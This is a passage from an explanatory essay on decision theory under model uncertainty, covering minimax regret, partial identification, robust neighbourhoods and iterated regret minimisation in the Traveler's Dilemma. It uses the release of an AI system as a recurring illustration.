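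Dominitz and Manski find a similar pattern in their work on medical treatment thresholds. With a correct prediction model and the right thresholds, maximum regret approaches zero as the sample grows. With a misspecified model, it commonly approaches a positive value that depends on both the model and how the analyst fits it. Even so, in calculations that assumed risk never falls as a patient characteristic rises, several misspecified models came close to zero maximum regret with suitably chosen thresholds. Those thresholds need not be the best ones for a correct model.

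They also found that a smaller sample sometimes gives a lower maximum regret. If a wrong model puts a patient on the wrong side of the threshold, a huge sample repeats the mistake every time, but random error in a small sample occasionally puts the patient on the right side.

### When more data cannot settle the question

Economists call an effect partially identified when even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow it down to a range. One cause is missing responses. Another is that nobody can observe how a person would have fared under a treatment they did not receive.

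Manski illustrates it with data on young male offenders in Utah. Judges sentenced 11% of them to confinement, and 23% of those committed no new offence in the next two years. Of the 89% who received other sentences, 41% committed none. Suppose a planner must choose one kind of sentence for everybody, and wants only to prevent reoffending. A planner who treats the judges' decisions as random will choose no confinement, because 41% is more than 23%. But the judges may have confined the people who were most likely to reoffend.

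If the planner assumes nothing about this, the worst case for confinement is that it would have failed for everyone who did not receive it, while all the confined offenders would have done well without it. Confinement would then succeed for 3% of offenders and the alternative for 47%, a regret of 0.45 after rounding. In the worst case for no confinement, it would succeed for 36% and confinement for 92%, a regret of 0.55. Minimax regret therefore selects confinement, the opposite of the as-if choice. Confinement has the smaller maximum regret largely because judges rarely used it, so its effect on most offenders is unknown and could be very good. This is a troubling reason to confine people, and the example does not account for the harm confinement does to them.

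If the state could divide offenders between the two sentences at random, it would confine 55% of them and have a maximum regret of only 0.25, because some offenders would get the better sentence whichever one that was. Sampling error can have a similar effect because it makes the choice of treatment vary by chance. When Manski simulated a rule that used data to choose a single treatment, its maximum regret rose from about 0.34 with 25 people to 0.40 with 100, because the larger sample made the choice vary less.

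*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) studies such problems more generally, with a new policy, a status quo and normally distributed data. It proves that if the data can leave open which of the two is better, no rule for using the data is worse than another in every state. Eliminating rules that are worse in every state therefore does not narrow the choice, and even a rule that adopts the policy only after bad results remains.

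Maximin may then lead the planner to ignore the data. This happens if the status quo has its worst payoff in a state where the new policy is no better. No rule can beat the status quo in that state, so no rule can guarantee more than the status quo's worst payoff, and the planner can secure that payoff by never adopting the policy. The condition holds in the earlier evaluation example, where withholding always has a payoff of 0. It fails in the price war, where withholding does worst when the system is sound and releasing would be better.

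Under minimax regret, the planner does use the data, but the rule may not give a single answer. Suppose the developer runs a test to estimate how much it would gain or lose by releasing the system instead of withholding it. The estimate *Y* has a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Because test users are unlike real users, the average test result may differ from the true effect by up to *k* in either direction. More testing reduces *σ* but not *k*. The developer can release to any share of its users, with gains and losses in proportion. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, show that the solution depends on whether

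$$k \le \sigma\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25\,\sigma$$

If it holds, releasing to everyone when *Y* is at least 0 and to nobody otherwise minimises maximum regret, and below the threshold this is the only solution. If *k* is larger, there are infinitely many solutions. One is to release to the share

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{Y}{\sqrt{2k^2/\pi - \sigma^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Another is to release to nobody when *Y* is below some negative cut-off, to everyone when it is above the matching positive one, and to a steadily rising share in between. Any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, which is why there are infinitely many.

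If *σ* = 10 and *k* = 50, a developer who sees a test result of 50 would release to 90% of users under the first of these rules and to all of them under the second. Both rules have a maximum regret of 25. The all-or-nothing rule has a maximum regret of about 33.7, because a test result slightly above zero leads to a full release even though the true effect could be a loss of nearly 50. When *σ* is large compared with *k*, the randomness of the test already makes the decision vary between release and withholding, so deliberate randomising brings no further benefit.

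In the earlier paper, Montiel Olea and colleagues consider solutions that depend only on a particular weighted average of the data and favour the policy more as that average rises. They prove that when *k* is large enough, every such solution must sometimes randomise. A rule outside this class can avoid an explicit lottery by using an irrelevant part of the data in place of a coin toss. They suggest the solution with the steadily rising share because it randomises over the narrowest range of results.

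If the sample is so large that only *k* matters, Montiel Olea and colleagues accept a form of as-if choice. The developer treats its estimate of the average test result as exact, but still allows the true effect to lie anywhere within *k* of it. With an estimate of 20 and *k* = 50, the developer would release to 70% of users. This is much safer than treating the test result as the true effect, which would mean releasing to everyone.

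If the first users can copy a dangerous system and pass it on, releasing it to only some users may not reduce the harm proportionally. The calculation would then support only a lottery between releasing to everyone and releasing to nobody, which few regulators would accept. The guarantee is also an average over all the test results that might have occurred. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of this literature, points out that a policymaker cannot use the minimax approach to judge how well the recommendation from the actual sample will perform.

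The number *k* is part of the model too. If *σ* is 10 and a developer believes that *k* is 5, they will use the all-or-nothing rule and calculate a maximum regret of about 3.1. If *k* is really 50, the rule's maximum regret is 33.7. Further testing with the same kind of users would never reveal the error.

### Choosing what the decision maker sees

So far the gaps in the data have been accidental, but somebody may create them on purpose. *Identification Design* (Rosenthal, 2026) analyses a researcher who cannot lie but can choose what to reveal to a policymaker. The policymaker understands what the researcher has concealed and considers every possibility consistent with what was revealed. An AI developer who decides which test results a regulator sees could be in a similar position.

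In Rosenthal's main example, half the population never has a good outcome, with or without treatment. In the other half, 50% do well without treatment and 25% with it. The overall success rates are therefore 0.25 without treatment and 0.125 with it, so a fully informed policymaker would treat nobody. The researcher, who wants everyone treated, reveals all the data except how the untreated people in the second half fared. The policymaker can work out that treatment has a success rate of 0.125, but the rate without treatment could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Under maximin, the policymaker treats everyone, because the worst possible success rate is 0.125 with treatment and 0 without it.

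The same trick does not work on a policymaker who minimises maximum regret. Maximum regret is 0.375 for treating everyone and 0.125 for treating nobody, so this policymaker still rejects the treatment. To steer a regret minimiser who must pick one treatment for everyone, the researcher can conceal all the data. Each treatment might then be the worst possible while another is the best possible, so all of them have the same maximum regret. Rosenthal proves that the researcher can make any treatment a solution this way, whatever the truth is. This control is rather weak because it depends on the policymaker breaking the tie in the researcher's favour.

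A policymaker who can randomise is harder to influence by selecting evidence. Choosing among *n* treatments with equal probability keeps the maximum regret to at most (*n* − 1)/*n* of the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. If the researcher's favourite treatment has the worst possible outcome and the others have the best, giving everyone the favourite has regret equal to that full difference. The policymaker always counts the truth as a possibility, so no selection of evidence can make that choice rational in this case.

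Rosenthal's result rules out complete control in every case, but the researcher may still have some influence. In the example with one concealed fact, a policymaker who can randomise minimises maximum regret by treating 25% of people. The share is zero under full disclosure and 50% if the researcher conceals everything.

Even this protection holds only if the policymaker's model includes the truth. Suppose the policymaker wrongly assumes that at most 10% of the untreated people in the second half did well. The policymaker would then calculate an overall success rate without treatment of at most 0.05, so treatment would look better in every state on the list. The policymaker would treat everyone and calculate a maximum regret of zero, but the true regret would be 0.125.

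## Can the rule be repaired by widening or weighting the model?

A decision-maker who doubts a model can prepare for other models close to it, or give some parts of the model more weight than others. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have developed many versions of both methods. They help mainly when the listed probabilities are somewhat wrong, and much less when a state is missing. Nearly all of them also add a number that somebody has to choose.

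### A penalty for straying from the model

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, describe a trade-off. A policymaker who considers only the best guess will ignore bad outcomes that deserve attention, while one who considers only bad outcomes may choose extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions. They compromise by considering every probability distribution over the states, but counting each one less the further it is from a reference model *q*. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues supply axioms for this approach.

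The usual measure of how far a model *p* lies from *q* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as *p* assigns more probability to states that are rare under *q*. If a serious flaw has a 1% chance under *q*, the divergence is 0.14 for a model that gives it a 10% chance and 1.6 for one that gives it 50%.

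Now imagine an adversary who picks *p* to make an option's expected regret as large as possible, but pays a penalty of *L* times the divergence. The result has a simple form:

$$\max_{p}\ \left\{E_p[r] - L\,D(p\,\|\,q)\right\} = L\,\log E_q\!\left[e^{r/L}\right]$$

Here *r* is the option's regret, and *E<sub>q</sub>* is an average using the probabilities in *q*. A small *L* means a smaller penalty when the adversary strays from *q*, so it represents more fear that *q* is wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues apply the criterion to utility rather than regret. *You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) applies it to regret, in this case the loss from wrongly approving or rejecting a drug.

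In an invented example, an option has a regret of 200 if there is a flaw and 0 otherwise, and *q* gives the flaw a 1% chance.

| Penalty *L* | Chance of a flaw in the adversary's model | Value of the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Without limit | 1% | 2 |
| 50 | 36% | 21.5 |
| 20 | 99.6% | 108 |
| Close to 0 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 200 |

The criterion therefore ranges from expected regret to maximum regret. The risky option looks better than a second option with a guaranteed regret of 30 when *L* is 50, but much worse when *L* is 20. The choice switches when *L* is about 43.

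A decision maker may also have several reference models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call these "structured" models because each has some scientific or practical reason behind it, as rival climate models do. "Unstructured" models have no such reason and serve only as a protective belt around the structured ones. The decision maker judges an option by its worst value over all the structured models, each with its own belt. As *L* grows without limit, the belts disappear, leaving only ambiguity about the structured models.

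The belt does not cover states to which *q* gives zero probability, because any *p* that gives such a state a positive probability has infinite divergence. In the example, if *q* rules out the flaw, the criterion is 0 for every *L*, even though the regret from the flaw would still be 200. The developer who left the catastrophe off the list is in this position. Listing it with a token probability is not a safe remedy. With a one-in-a-million chance and a regret of 200, the criterion is 0.44 when *L* is 20 and 62 when *L* is 10.

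Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, use a hard limit on the divergence instead of a penalty. The worst model within the limit still multiplies each state's probability by an exponential function of its loss. They apply this method to plain losses and to the "regret" of choosing one option over another. They also assume a ceiling on losses, which they suggest a financial analyst could set as high as the GDP of the United States. The ceiling can matter a great deal. When *L* is 20, raising the possible regret in the example from 200 to 400 raises the expected regret from 2 to 4, but the criterion from 108 to 308.

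Watson and Holmes's vaccination example shows that the kind of error matters as well as its size. Under the reference model, treating patients as they fall ill has a slightly lower expected cost than vaccinating the population, but its cost is more variable. If an adversary chooses how the model changes, a tiny divergence is enough to make vaccination look better. When Watson and Holmes instead changed the model at random around the reference, treating patients was still more likely to be the better option, even after large changes. People who expect ordinary modelling errors could therefore reasonably disagree with people who fear the worst error of a given size about which option to choose.

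### Doubts about the list and doubts about each item

Several papers from 2026 account for ambiguity and misspecification separately in the calculation. In Adusumilli's example, Alice must approve or reject a drug for the whole United States after a trial conducted only in Pennsylvania. She faces ambiguity because she has no trustworthy probabilities for the drug's national effect. She also faces possible misspecification because she doubts that Pennsylvania is representative, so the trial data may not relate to the national effect as her model assumes.

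In Adusumilli's analysis, Alice responds to ambiguity by looking for the least favourable probabilities of the national effect, and to fear of misspecification by replacing her regret with an exponential of it. With large samples, this fear does not change her decision, but it does weaken her guarantee. She should approve the drug if the standard estimate of its effect is positive, whatever the value of *L*. The worst value of her criterion, measured in standard errors of the estimate, is about 0.17 without any fear of misspecification, 0.24 when *L* is one standard error and 0.41 when *L* is half of one.

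This seems to conflict with the earlier result from Montiel Olea and colleagues, in which the difference between test users and real users could justify a partial release. With *σ* = 10, *k* = 50 and a test result of 5, one of their solutions releases the system to 55% of users, while Adusumilli's rule would release it to all. The two analyses describe the error differently, as Montiel Olea and colleagues allow any bias up to *k*, whereas Adusumilli penalises departures from the whole probability model equally in both directions. If a developer's testers are consistently gentler than real attackers, the error runs in only one direction, so the advice to carry on as if the model were correct would be hard to defend.

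Adusumilli also allows only approval or rejection. If a planner can treat a share of the population, counting large regrets more than proportionally can change the decision. *Producing Policy Recommendations* describes work by Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu on minimising the average squared regret. For an estimate *Y* with standard error *σ*, their rule treats the share

$$\frac{e^{2.46\,Y/\sigma}}{1+e^{2.46\,Y/\sigma}}$$

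The planner treats 77% of people when the result is half a standard error above zero, and 92% when it is one standard error above zero. The planner gives up some average performance to avoid large regrets caused by an unlucky sample.

A researcher may trust some parts of a model more than others. In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) imagine an experiment run by two teams, only one of which the researcher trusts. The researcher can require the trusted team's data to follow the model and allow anything in the other team's data. This is a constraint, since it either allows or forbids each alternative model, with no penalty for distance from the original. They propose combining constraints with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, so that a researcher can keep the well-supported assumptions and doubt the rest. They study the estimation of unknown quantities, and under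 squared error the maximum-likelihood estimate often remains the best.

The difference between a constraint and a penalty affects choices. In the earlier choice between a certain regret of 30 and a 1% chance of a regret of 200, the certain regret is preferable when *L* is 20, because 30 is less than 108. If all regrets shrink to a tenth of their size, the values become 3 and 0.34, and the preference reverses. Andrews and colleagues explain that only constraints satisfy an axiom called certainty independence, which rules out such reversals. A penalty can therefore make a person bolder about small decisions than about larger versions of the same decisions. That may be sensible, but a value of *L* chosen for one scale of decision cannot simply be reused for another.

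*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) goes further, with separate settings for how much ambiguity the person perceives, how much they dislike it, and how much they fear that the whole list is wrong. Formenti makes a similar separation for players in games. Separating these settings makes the source of a disagreement easier to identify. Two regulators might agree about what they don't know but differ in how much they trust the models, and collecting more data would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

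### Reaching states that the model rules out

A different measure of distance can bring in states to which the reference model gives no probability. Think of probability as sand spread along a scale. The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one heap into another, counting both how much sand moves and how far. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, use the general form

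$$W_m(P,Q) = \left(\min\ E\left[\,\|x-y\|^m\,\right]\right)^{1/m}$$

where *x* is where a grain of probability starts under *P*, *y* is where it ends under *Q*, and the minimum is over all ways of moving the grains.

If every flaw costs 60 in the developer's model, the Kullback-Leibler divergence to a model in which 1% of flaws cost 1,000 is infinite. The type-1 Wasserstein distance (*m* = 1) is only 9.4, because 1% of the probability moves by 940. A type-1 neighbourhood of radius 9.4 therefore includes a model with a loss more than 16 times the largest in the developer's model. With *m* = 2, long moves count for more and the distance is 94. A type-2 neighbourhood of radius 9.4 would allow a loss of 1,000 with a probability of at most 0.01%.

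But the larger loss has to be on the developer's scale. The developer can extend a scale of repair costs to larger costs without anyone knowing what would cause them, but the scale can't cover users copying the system and passing it on unless somebody has decided how far that is from an ordinary flaw and what each option's payoff would then be. This is part of Manski's complaint that such neighbourhoods start from the model rather than from the possible states.

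Widening the model can also leave the advice unchanged. *Producing Policy Recommendations* reports a result by Adjaho and Christensen for policies tested in one population and applied in another. Suppose the mix of people stays the same, outcomes have no lower limit, and they can shift within a Wasserstein neighbourhood of radius *ε*. Every policy's worst-case welfare then falls by exactly *ε*, so the policies keep their order. In related work, Kido builds the neighbourhood differently, and the best policy can change.

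### Worst loss or worst regret?

A decision maker who has widened the model still has to choose what to guard against. The most common approach in machine learning is distributionally robust optimisation, which picks the option with the lowest expected loss under the worst probabilities in the neighbourhood. It is a form of maximin and, like other forms, can have trouble with situations that are bad for every option.

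Agarwal and Zhang (2022) prove in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* that minimising the worst-case loss does not guarantee small regret on every test population, and that minimising the worst-case regret does under suitable conditions. In an invented example, a program will be used on either clear or blurred images, and even the best possible program misreads 4% of the clear ones and 40% of the blurred ones. Program A misreads 30% and 40%, and program B misreads 5% and 42%. Minimising the worst-case error selects A, because its worst error rate is 40% and B's is 42%. But A's regret on clear images is 26 percentage points, while B is never more than 2 points from the best. Agarwal and Zhang's test populations are all reweightings of the training data, so the guarantee does not cover a kind of image that never appears in training.

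Later results show that the choice of criterion often matters less than this example suggests. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, study fitting linear formulas when the real population may be up to a type-2 Wasserstein distance *ε* from the observed one. As *ε* approaches zero, many simple methods, including minimising the worst loss, reach the best possible rate, with regret proportional to *ε*². For a fixed *ε*, minimising the worst loss still reaches the best rate under a condition on the structure of the data. In other cases, its regret exceeds that rate by a factor that depends on the number of dimensions. Minimising the worst regret keeps the best rate in those cases too, as does a simpler method that penalises large coefficients in a particular way.

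Fiechtner and Blanchet also find cases in which robust regret gives the same answer as trusting the data. A simple example is estimating an average under squared error. If the data have an average of *m* and the true average could be up to *δ* away in either direction, an estimate *θ* has a maximum regret of (|*θ* − *m*| + *δ*)², which is smallest at *θ* = *m* for any *δ*. They prove the same result for all strictly convex quadratic losses when the distance is of type 2 or higher.

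The answers differ in problems with kinks, such as how many newspapers a seller should order. In Fiechtner and Blanchet's example, each paper costs 0.1 and sells for 2, and demand is roughly normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A seller who trusts the data orders 116.60 copies. One who minimises the worst expected loss over a type-2 neighbourhood of radius 10 orders 111.54. But an unsold copy costs the seller 0.1, while a missed sale costs 1.9. The larger order earns more across much of the neighbourhood, and by a much wider margin than the smaller order does elsewhere.

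They compare each order with the best single order for the true distribution of demand. An alternative is to compare it with the best order for each day's actual demand, which nobody could have known in advance. If demand is known to be 80 or 120 with equal probability, ordering 120 is the best policy and has no regret compared with the best single order. Compared with the best order for each day, it has an average regret of 2, because 40 copies go unsold on half the days.

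Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, object that minimising regret can lead to more optimistic decisions than trusting the prediction, which they regard as paradoxical in a method meant to guard against error. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that this optimism is appropriate when the possible gains outweigh the possible losses. Greater uncertainty about demand is a reason to order more newspapers if missed sales are expensive, and fewer if unsold copies are.

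The same thing can happen with an AI release. If the developer allows the payoff from releasing a sound system to be anything from 100 to 140, staging has a larger maximum regret than releasing, just as it did when the developer listed the full-scale option. The developer therefore releases the system to everyone. Fiechtner and Blanchet's reply is fair if the extra gain is a real possibility, but less convincing if the gain is there only because a formula extended the range equally above and below an estimate.

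Widening the model can also make the worst regret hard to compute. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that calculating it over a Wasserstein neighbourhood is NP-hard even for simple losses made of straight-line pieces, so a fast method that works in every case is unlikely. The worst loss is easy to compute for the same problems. Their approximation of the worst regret is much faster than the exact calculation, and its error grows at most in proportion to the neighbourhood's radius.

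### Several sets of probabilities, with weights

A decision maker can also list several probability models, work out each option's expected regret under each model, and choose the option whose largest expected regret is smallest. This is ordinary minimax regret if the list includes every possible assignment of probabilities, and it gives the same choices as maximising expected utility if the list has only one.

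In Halpern and Leung's example of the robot that fell downstairs, suppose the chance that only one cupcake broke is between 45% and 70%. The largest expected regrets are 5,500 for carrying on, 7,000 for going back and 4,999 for counting, so the robot counts. If the range is 55% to 70%, the largest expected regret for carrying on drops to 4,500 and the robot carries on. The robot's choice therefore depends on the limits of the range, and there is rarely a good reason to accept 55% and rule out 54%.

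Halpern and Leung also identify a problem with learning. Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cakes are intact. Intuitively, this favours the hypothesis that one cake broke over the hypothesis that ten did. But the standard method updates each hypothesis separately, and each still assigns probability 1 to its own number of broken cakes. The robot would still stop to count after hearing that 990 cakes were intact.

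Their remedy is to attach a weight *α<sub>P</sub>* between 0 and 1 to each probability model *P* and to minimise

$$\max_{P}\ \alpha_P \sum_{s \in S} P(s)\, r(c,s)$$

After new evidence, weighted regret multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the evidence, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. The report about 100 intact cakes had a probability of 0.9 if one cake broke and about 0.35 if ten did. If the two hypotheses started with equal weights, the second now has a weight of about 0.39. The weighted maximum regret is about 3,900 for carrying on, 4,999 for counting and 10,000 for going back, so the robot carries on. A report of 74 intact cakes would have changed its choice.

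The robot updates the weights like probabilities when evidence arrives, but it never averages the hypotheses into a single forecast. This allows for ambiguity at the start and lets it fade as evidence builds up. The robot's choices still depend on the menu of available options.

Weighting also doesn't add a hypothesis that nobody listed. If observations keep coming from the same source, the weight of the listed model closest to that source almost surely approaches 1 and the other weights approach 0. This is what a learner should want if the true model is on the list. Otherwise, the learner ends up maximising expected utility with the closest wrong model and can't tell from the weights that anything is missing. Halpern and Leung also warn that their updating suits only a stable source. It would not suit a series of coins with different biases or, presumably, attackers who change their methods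 after each attempt.

### Asking more evidence of an innovation

One can instead weight the two kinds of mistake. Aleksey Tetenov (2012), whose work is reviewed in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, considers a planner who minds adopting a bad innovation more than missing a good one. The planner multiplies the maximum regret from wrongly adopting by a number *K*, then minimises the larger of that product and the maximum regret from wrongly rejecting.

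When the estimated benefit is normally distributed, the planner should adopt the innovation if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold is zero when *K* = 1 and about 0.85 standard errors when *K* = 10. With *K* = 10, a developer whose test has a standard error of 10 would release only after an estimated gain of at least 8.5.

Requiring significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test amounts to setting *K* at about 102, and requiring it at the 1% level amounts to setting *K* at about 970. Few people who use the 5% level have decided that adopting a harmful innovation is a hundred times worse than rejecting a useful one. At that level, the maximum regret is about 0.008 standard errors from adopting a harmful innovation and 0.84 from rejecting a useful one. A threshold of zero would make both about 0.17.

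*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticises medical research for treating the two error probabilities so differently while ignoring how much harm each error does. It argues that regret corrects this by treating both kinds of error alike and multiplying each probability by the welfare lost. On that argument, a planner who thinks a harmful release is especially serious should include that in the payoffs, and adding *K* as well would count the same harm twice.

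That is right if the payoffs are complete. *K* is easier to justify when an innovation's harms are harder to foresee than those of the status quo, or fall on people who had no say. Even then it is a rough allowance, because it multiplies only the regret already in the model. If every listed state favours the innovation, the maximum regret from wrongly adopting it is zero, whatever the value of *K*.

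### Who chooses the width?

Critics can fairly ask how the radius or penalty is chosen for any of these neighbourhoods. Watson and Holmes call the calibration of the Kullback-Leibler divergence an open problem. One of their suggestions is to stop widening the neighbourhood when the worst model puts 99% of its probability on 1% of the simulated cases. This rule is easy to apply but has little to do with how wrong the model is likely to be.

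Adusumilli sharpens the complaint against fixed limits, such as *k*, on the difference between the trial's effect and the true one. Such a limit depends on how one measures distance, and it may not give the same protection everywhere. Alice might worry much less about Pennsylvania being unusual if the drug worked for 90% of people there than if it worked for 10%.

Some researchers set the radius from data. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) looks for the smallest neighbourhood that contains the true distribution at a chosen confidence level. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a radius that shrinks towards zero as calibration data and simulated scenarios accumulate. Using data in this way answers the objection well where there are many independent observations from the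 setting in which the decision will apply, but it is of little use for a new kind of accident. The first method also guarantees coverage only for distributions in a class that the analyst has specified.

Kurtz and van Parys consider every width instead of choosing one. At each width, they compare an option's worst-case cost with the lowest worst-case cost that somebody who knew the size of the prediction error could have achieved. They then look for an option that keeps this gap small at every width. The costs in this table are invented.

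| Option | Cost if the error is small | Medium | Large | Largest gap from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 60 | 200 | 130 |
| Middle | 20 | 50 | 100 | 30 |
| Cautious | 70 | 70 | 70 | 60 |

The best costs are 10, 50 and 70, so the middle option is never more than 30 above the best. This is minimax regret again, with the size of the error in place of the state. It removes the need to guess the size, but someone still has to decide in which directions the prediction could be wrong.

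Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat the penalty as an index of how much the decision maker fears misspecification, which makes it an attitude rather than something to estimate. That is coherent, but a regulator who withheld a product would find it hard to justify the decision to the public by citing their own level of fear.

In practice it may be enough to find where the choice changes. Watson and Holmes recommend plotting the results against the radius and looking for the points at which one option overtakes another. In the example with a certain regret of 30 and a 1% chance of 200, the user would only have to justify setting *L* above or below 43, not an exact value. The plot would not help with the flaw that *q* rules out, because the risky option would score 0 at every value of *L* and always rank first.

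## What is iterated regret minimisation, and what if the other players are misjudged?

In a game, each player is unsure what the others will do, whereas the uncertainty in the release example was about the system. Halpern and Pass therefore use the other players' strategies as the states, and repeat the regret calculation as the players rule strategies out.

### The deletion procedure

A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. At any stage, let *S<sub>i</sub>* be the strategies that player *i* still has, and *S<sub>−i</sub>* the combinations that the other players still have. If *u<sub>i</sub>(a, z)* is player *i*'s payoff from strategy *a* when the others play *z*, the maximum regret of *a* is

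$$\max_{z \in S_{-i}}\left[\max_{b \in S_i} u_i(b,z) - u_i(a,z)\right]$$

Each player deletes every strategy that does not have the smallest maximum regret. All the players do this at the same time, then recalculate regret using only the remaining strategies, and repeat until there is nothing left to delete. Halpern and Pass prove that every player always keeps at least one strategy. They also warn that different strategies may remain if the players delete only some of the failing ones in each round.

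Their main example is the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994. An airline has damaged two travellers' identical luggage. Each traveller separately claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims match, the airline pays each traveller that amount. Otherwise it takes the lower claim as the true value, pays the lower claimant *p* dollars more than that value, and pays the higher claimant *p* dollars less.

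Suppose that *p* is 2. The best reply to almost any claim is to ask for one dollar less, which earns one dollar more than the other traveller's claim. Someone who claims more than the other traveller gets two dollars less than that traveller's claim, a regret of 3. Claiming much too little can lead to more regret. For example, a claim of 95 earns 97 against a claim of 100, when 99 would have earned 101, so its regret is 4. The first round keeps only the five claims from 96 to 100, because each has a maximum regret of 3 and every lower claim has more.

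In the second round, each traveller considers only claims from 96 to 100, for themselves and for the other traveller. The table shows the regrets.

| Own claim | Other claims 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 98 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 99 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

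Only 97 survives, and this depends on players measuring regret against their own surviving strategies. The best reply to 96 in the full game is 95, but the traveller deleted 95 in the first round. Bobbio (2017), in *A plausibility model for Iterated Eliminating Regret-Dominated Strategies algorithm*, points out that if 95 still counts as an alternative, the regret of 97 against 96 is 3, and all five claims survive. The dispute about whether forgone options should count therefore affects games too.

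### Do people play this way?

Economists most often predict play with a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own. If both travellers claim 100, either could do better by claiming 99. The other would then prefer 98, and so on down to 2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2, for any penalty above 1.

In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) had members of the Game Theory Society, who presumably knew this argument, play the game with *p* at 2. Of the 51 who took part, 45 chose a single claim. According to Halpern and Pass, 33 of the 45 claimed at least 95, and only three claimed 2. Against all the entries, a claim of 97 earned the most, averaging $85.09, and a claim of 2 earned the least, averaging $3.92.

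The claim of 97 did best, but this does not show that anyone arrived at it by minimising regret. A fifth of the entrants claimed the full 100, which rewarded anyone who claimed slightly less. Becker and colleagues suggest instead that players were uncertain about what kind of opponent they faced, and most of the observed strategies fit an equilibrium of a game with that uncertainty.

Experiments by Monica Capra and colleagues (1999) varied the penalty. With a small *p*, people made high claims and kept making them when the game was repeated. With a large *p*, they started much lower and reached the lowest claim after a few rounds. The Nash equilibrium doesn't change with *p*, but the claim that survives iterated regret minimisation does. It is 101 − 2*p* for penalties from 2 to 49, which gives 81 when *p* is 10 and 51 when *p* is 25. For penalties of 50 or more, Halpern and Pass give the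 answer as 2. (It is actually 3 until *p* reaches 97, because a claim of 3 has a maximum regret of 96 and a claim of 2 has 97, but this hardly matters.)

The experiment in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* varied each player's penalty separately. Raising only a player's own penalty lowered their claims as much as raising both penalties did. That fits the first round of deletion, because a player's regret depends only on their own payoffs. But when a player's own penalty was low, raising only the other player's penalty also lowered their claims. Iterated regret minimisation does not predict this, because under it a traveller with a penalty of 2 should claim 97 whether the other's penalty is 2 or 25.

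A simpler theory also predicts claims of about 97. In level-*k* models, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 player, and so on. If the other traveller is equally likely to make any claim from 2 to 100, raising one's own claim from *m* to *m* + 1 changes the expected payoff by

$$\frac{100 - 2p - m}{99}$$

Raising the claim therefore increases the expected payoff until the claim reaches 100 − 2*p*, and one more dollar makes no difference. With *p* at 2, the best claims are 96 and 97. Someone who maximises expected payoff against a random opponent, without considering regret, would behave almost exactly as Halpern and Pass predict, and would also claim less as the penalty rises.

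García-Pola (2020), in *Do people minimize regret in strategic situations?*, found that level-1 reasoning and minimax regret make the same prediction in surprisingly many of the games used in earlier experiments. He designed new games in which the two predictions differ. In these games, and in data that Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford published in 2006, nobody systematically minimised regret. This is strong evidence against iterated regret minimisation as a description of behaviour, since people who don't perform the first round of deletion are unlikely to perform the second.

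In the Centipede Game, which is a similar case, two players take turns to stop the game or continue. A player does better by stopping than by letting the other stop next, but both gain if the game lasts two more rounds. In a Nash equilibrium the first player stops at once. Real players usually continue for a while, as they would under iterated regret minimisation. However, García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2019), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, found that no single model explained these choices. Level-*k* reasoning accounted for some people's choices. For others, the best explanation was a model in which players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more.

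The feeling of regret may also work differently in games. In *Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games* (Vravosinos, 2023), people felt less regret about a poor choice when they could blame the other player for not making a better one. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026) note in *Regret in Games* that a player who declines to enter a game may never learn how the other would have responded. That player's regret must depend on what they believe would have happened. A player using iterated regret minimisation needs no such belief, because they calculate regret separately for every possible response.

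People may fail to follow a rule that would serve them well. Franke and Galeazzi, in *On the Evolution of Choice Principles*, simulated competition between utility maximisers and regret minimisers over many randomly generated games, with a penalty for deeper reasoning about opponents. Regret minimisers could outperform utility maximisers. This gives some support to the rule as advice, though developers and governments rarely face games drawn at random.

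### Why the players don't go on to 96

If each traveller knew that the other would claim 97, each should claim 96 and expect to receive 98. So players who claim 97 cannot be certain that everyone will follow the procedure to the end. Halpern and Pass needed another explanation of why an intelligent player would stop at 97.

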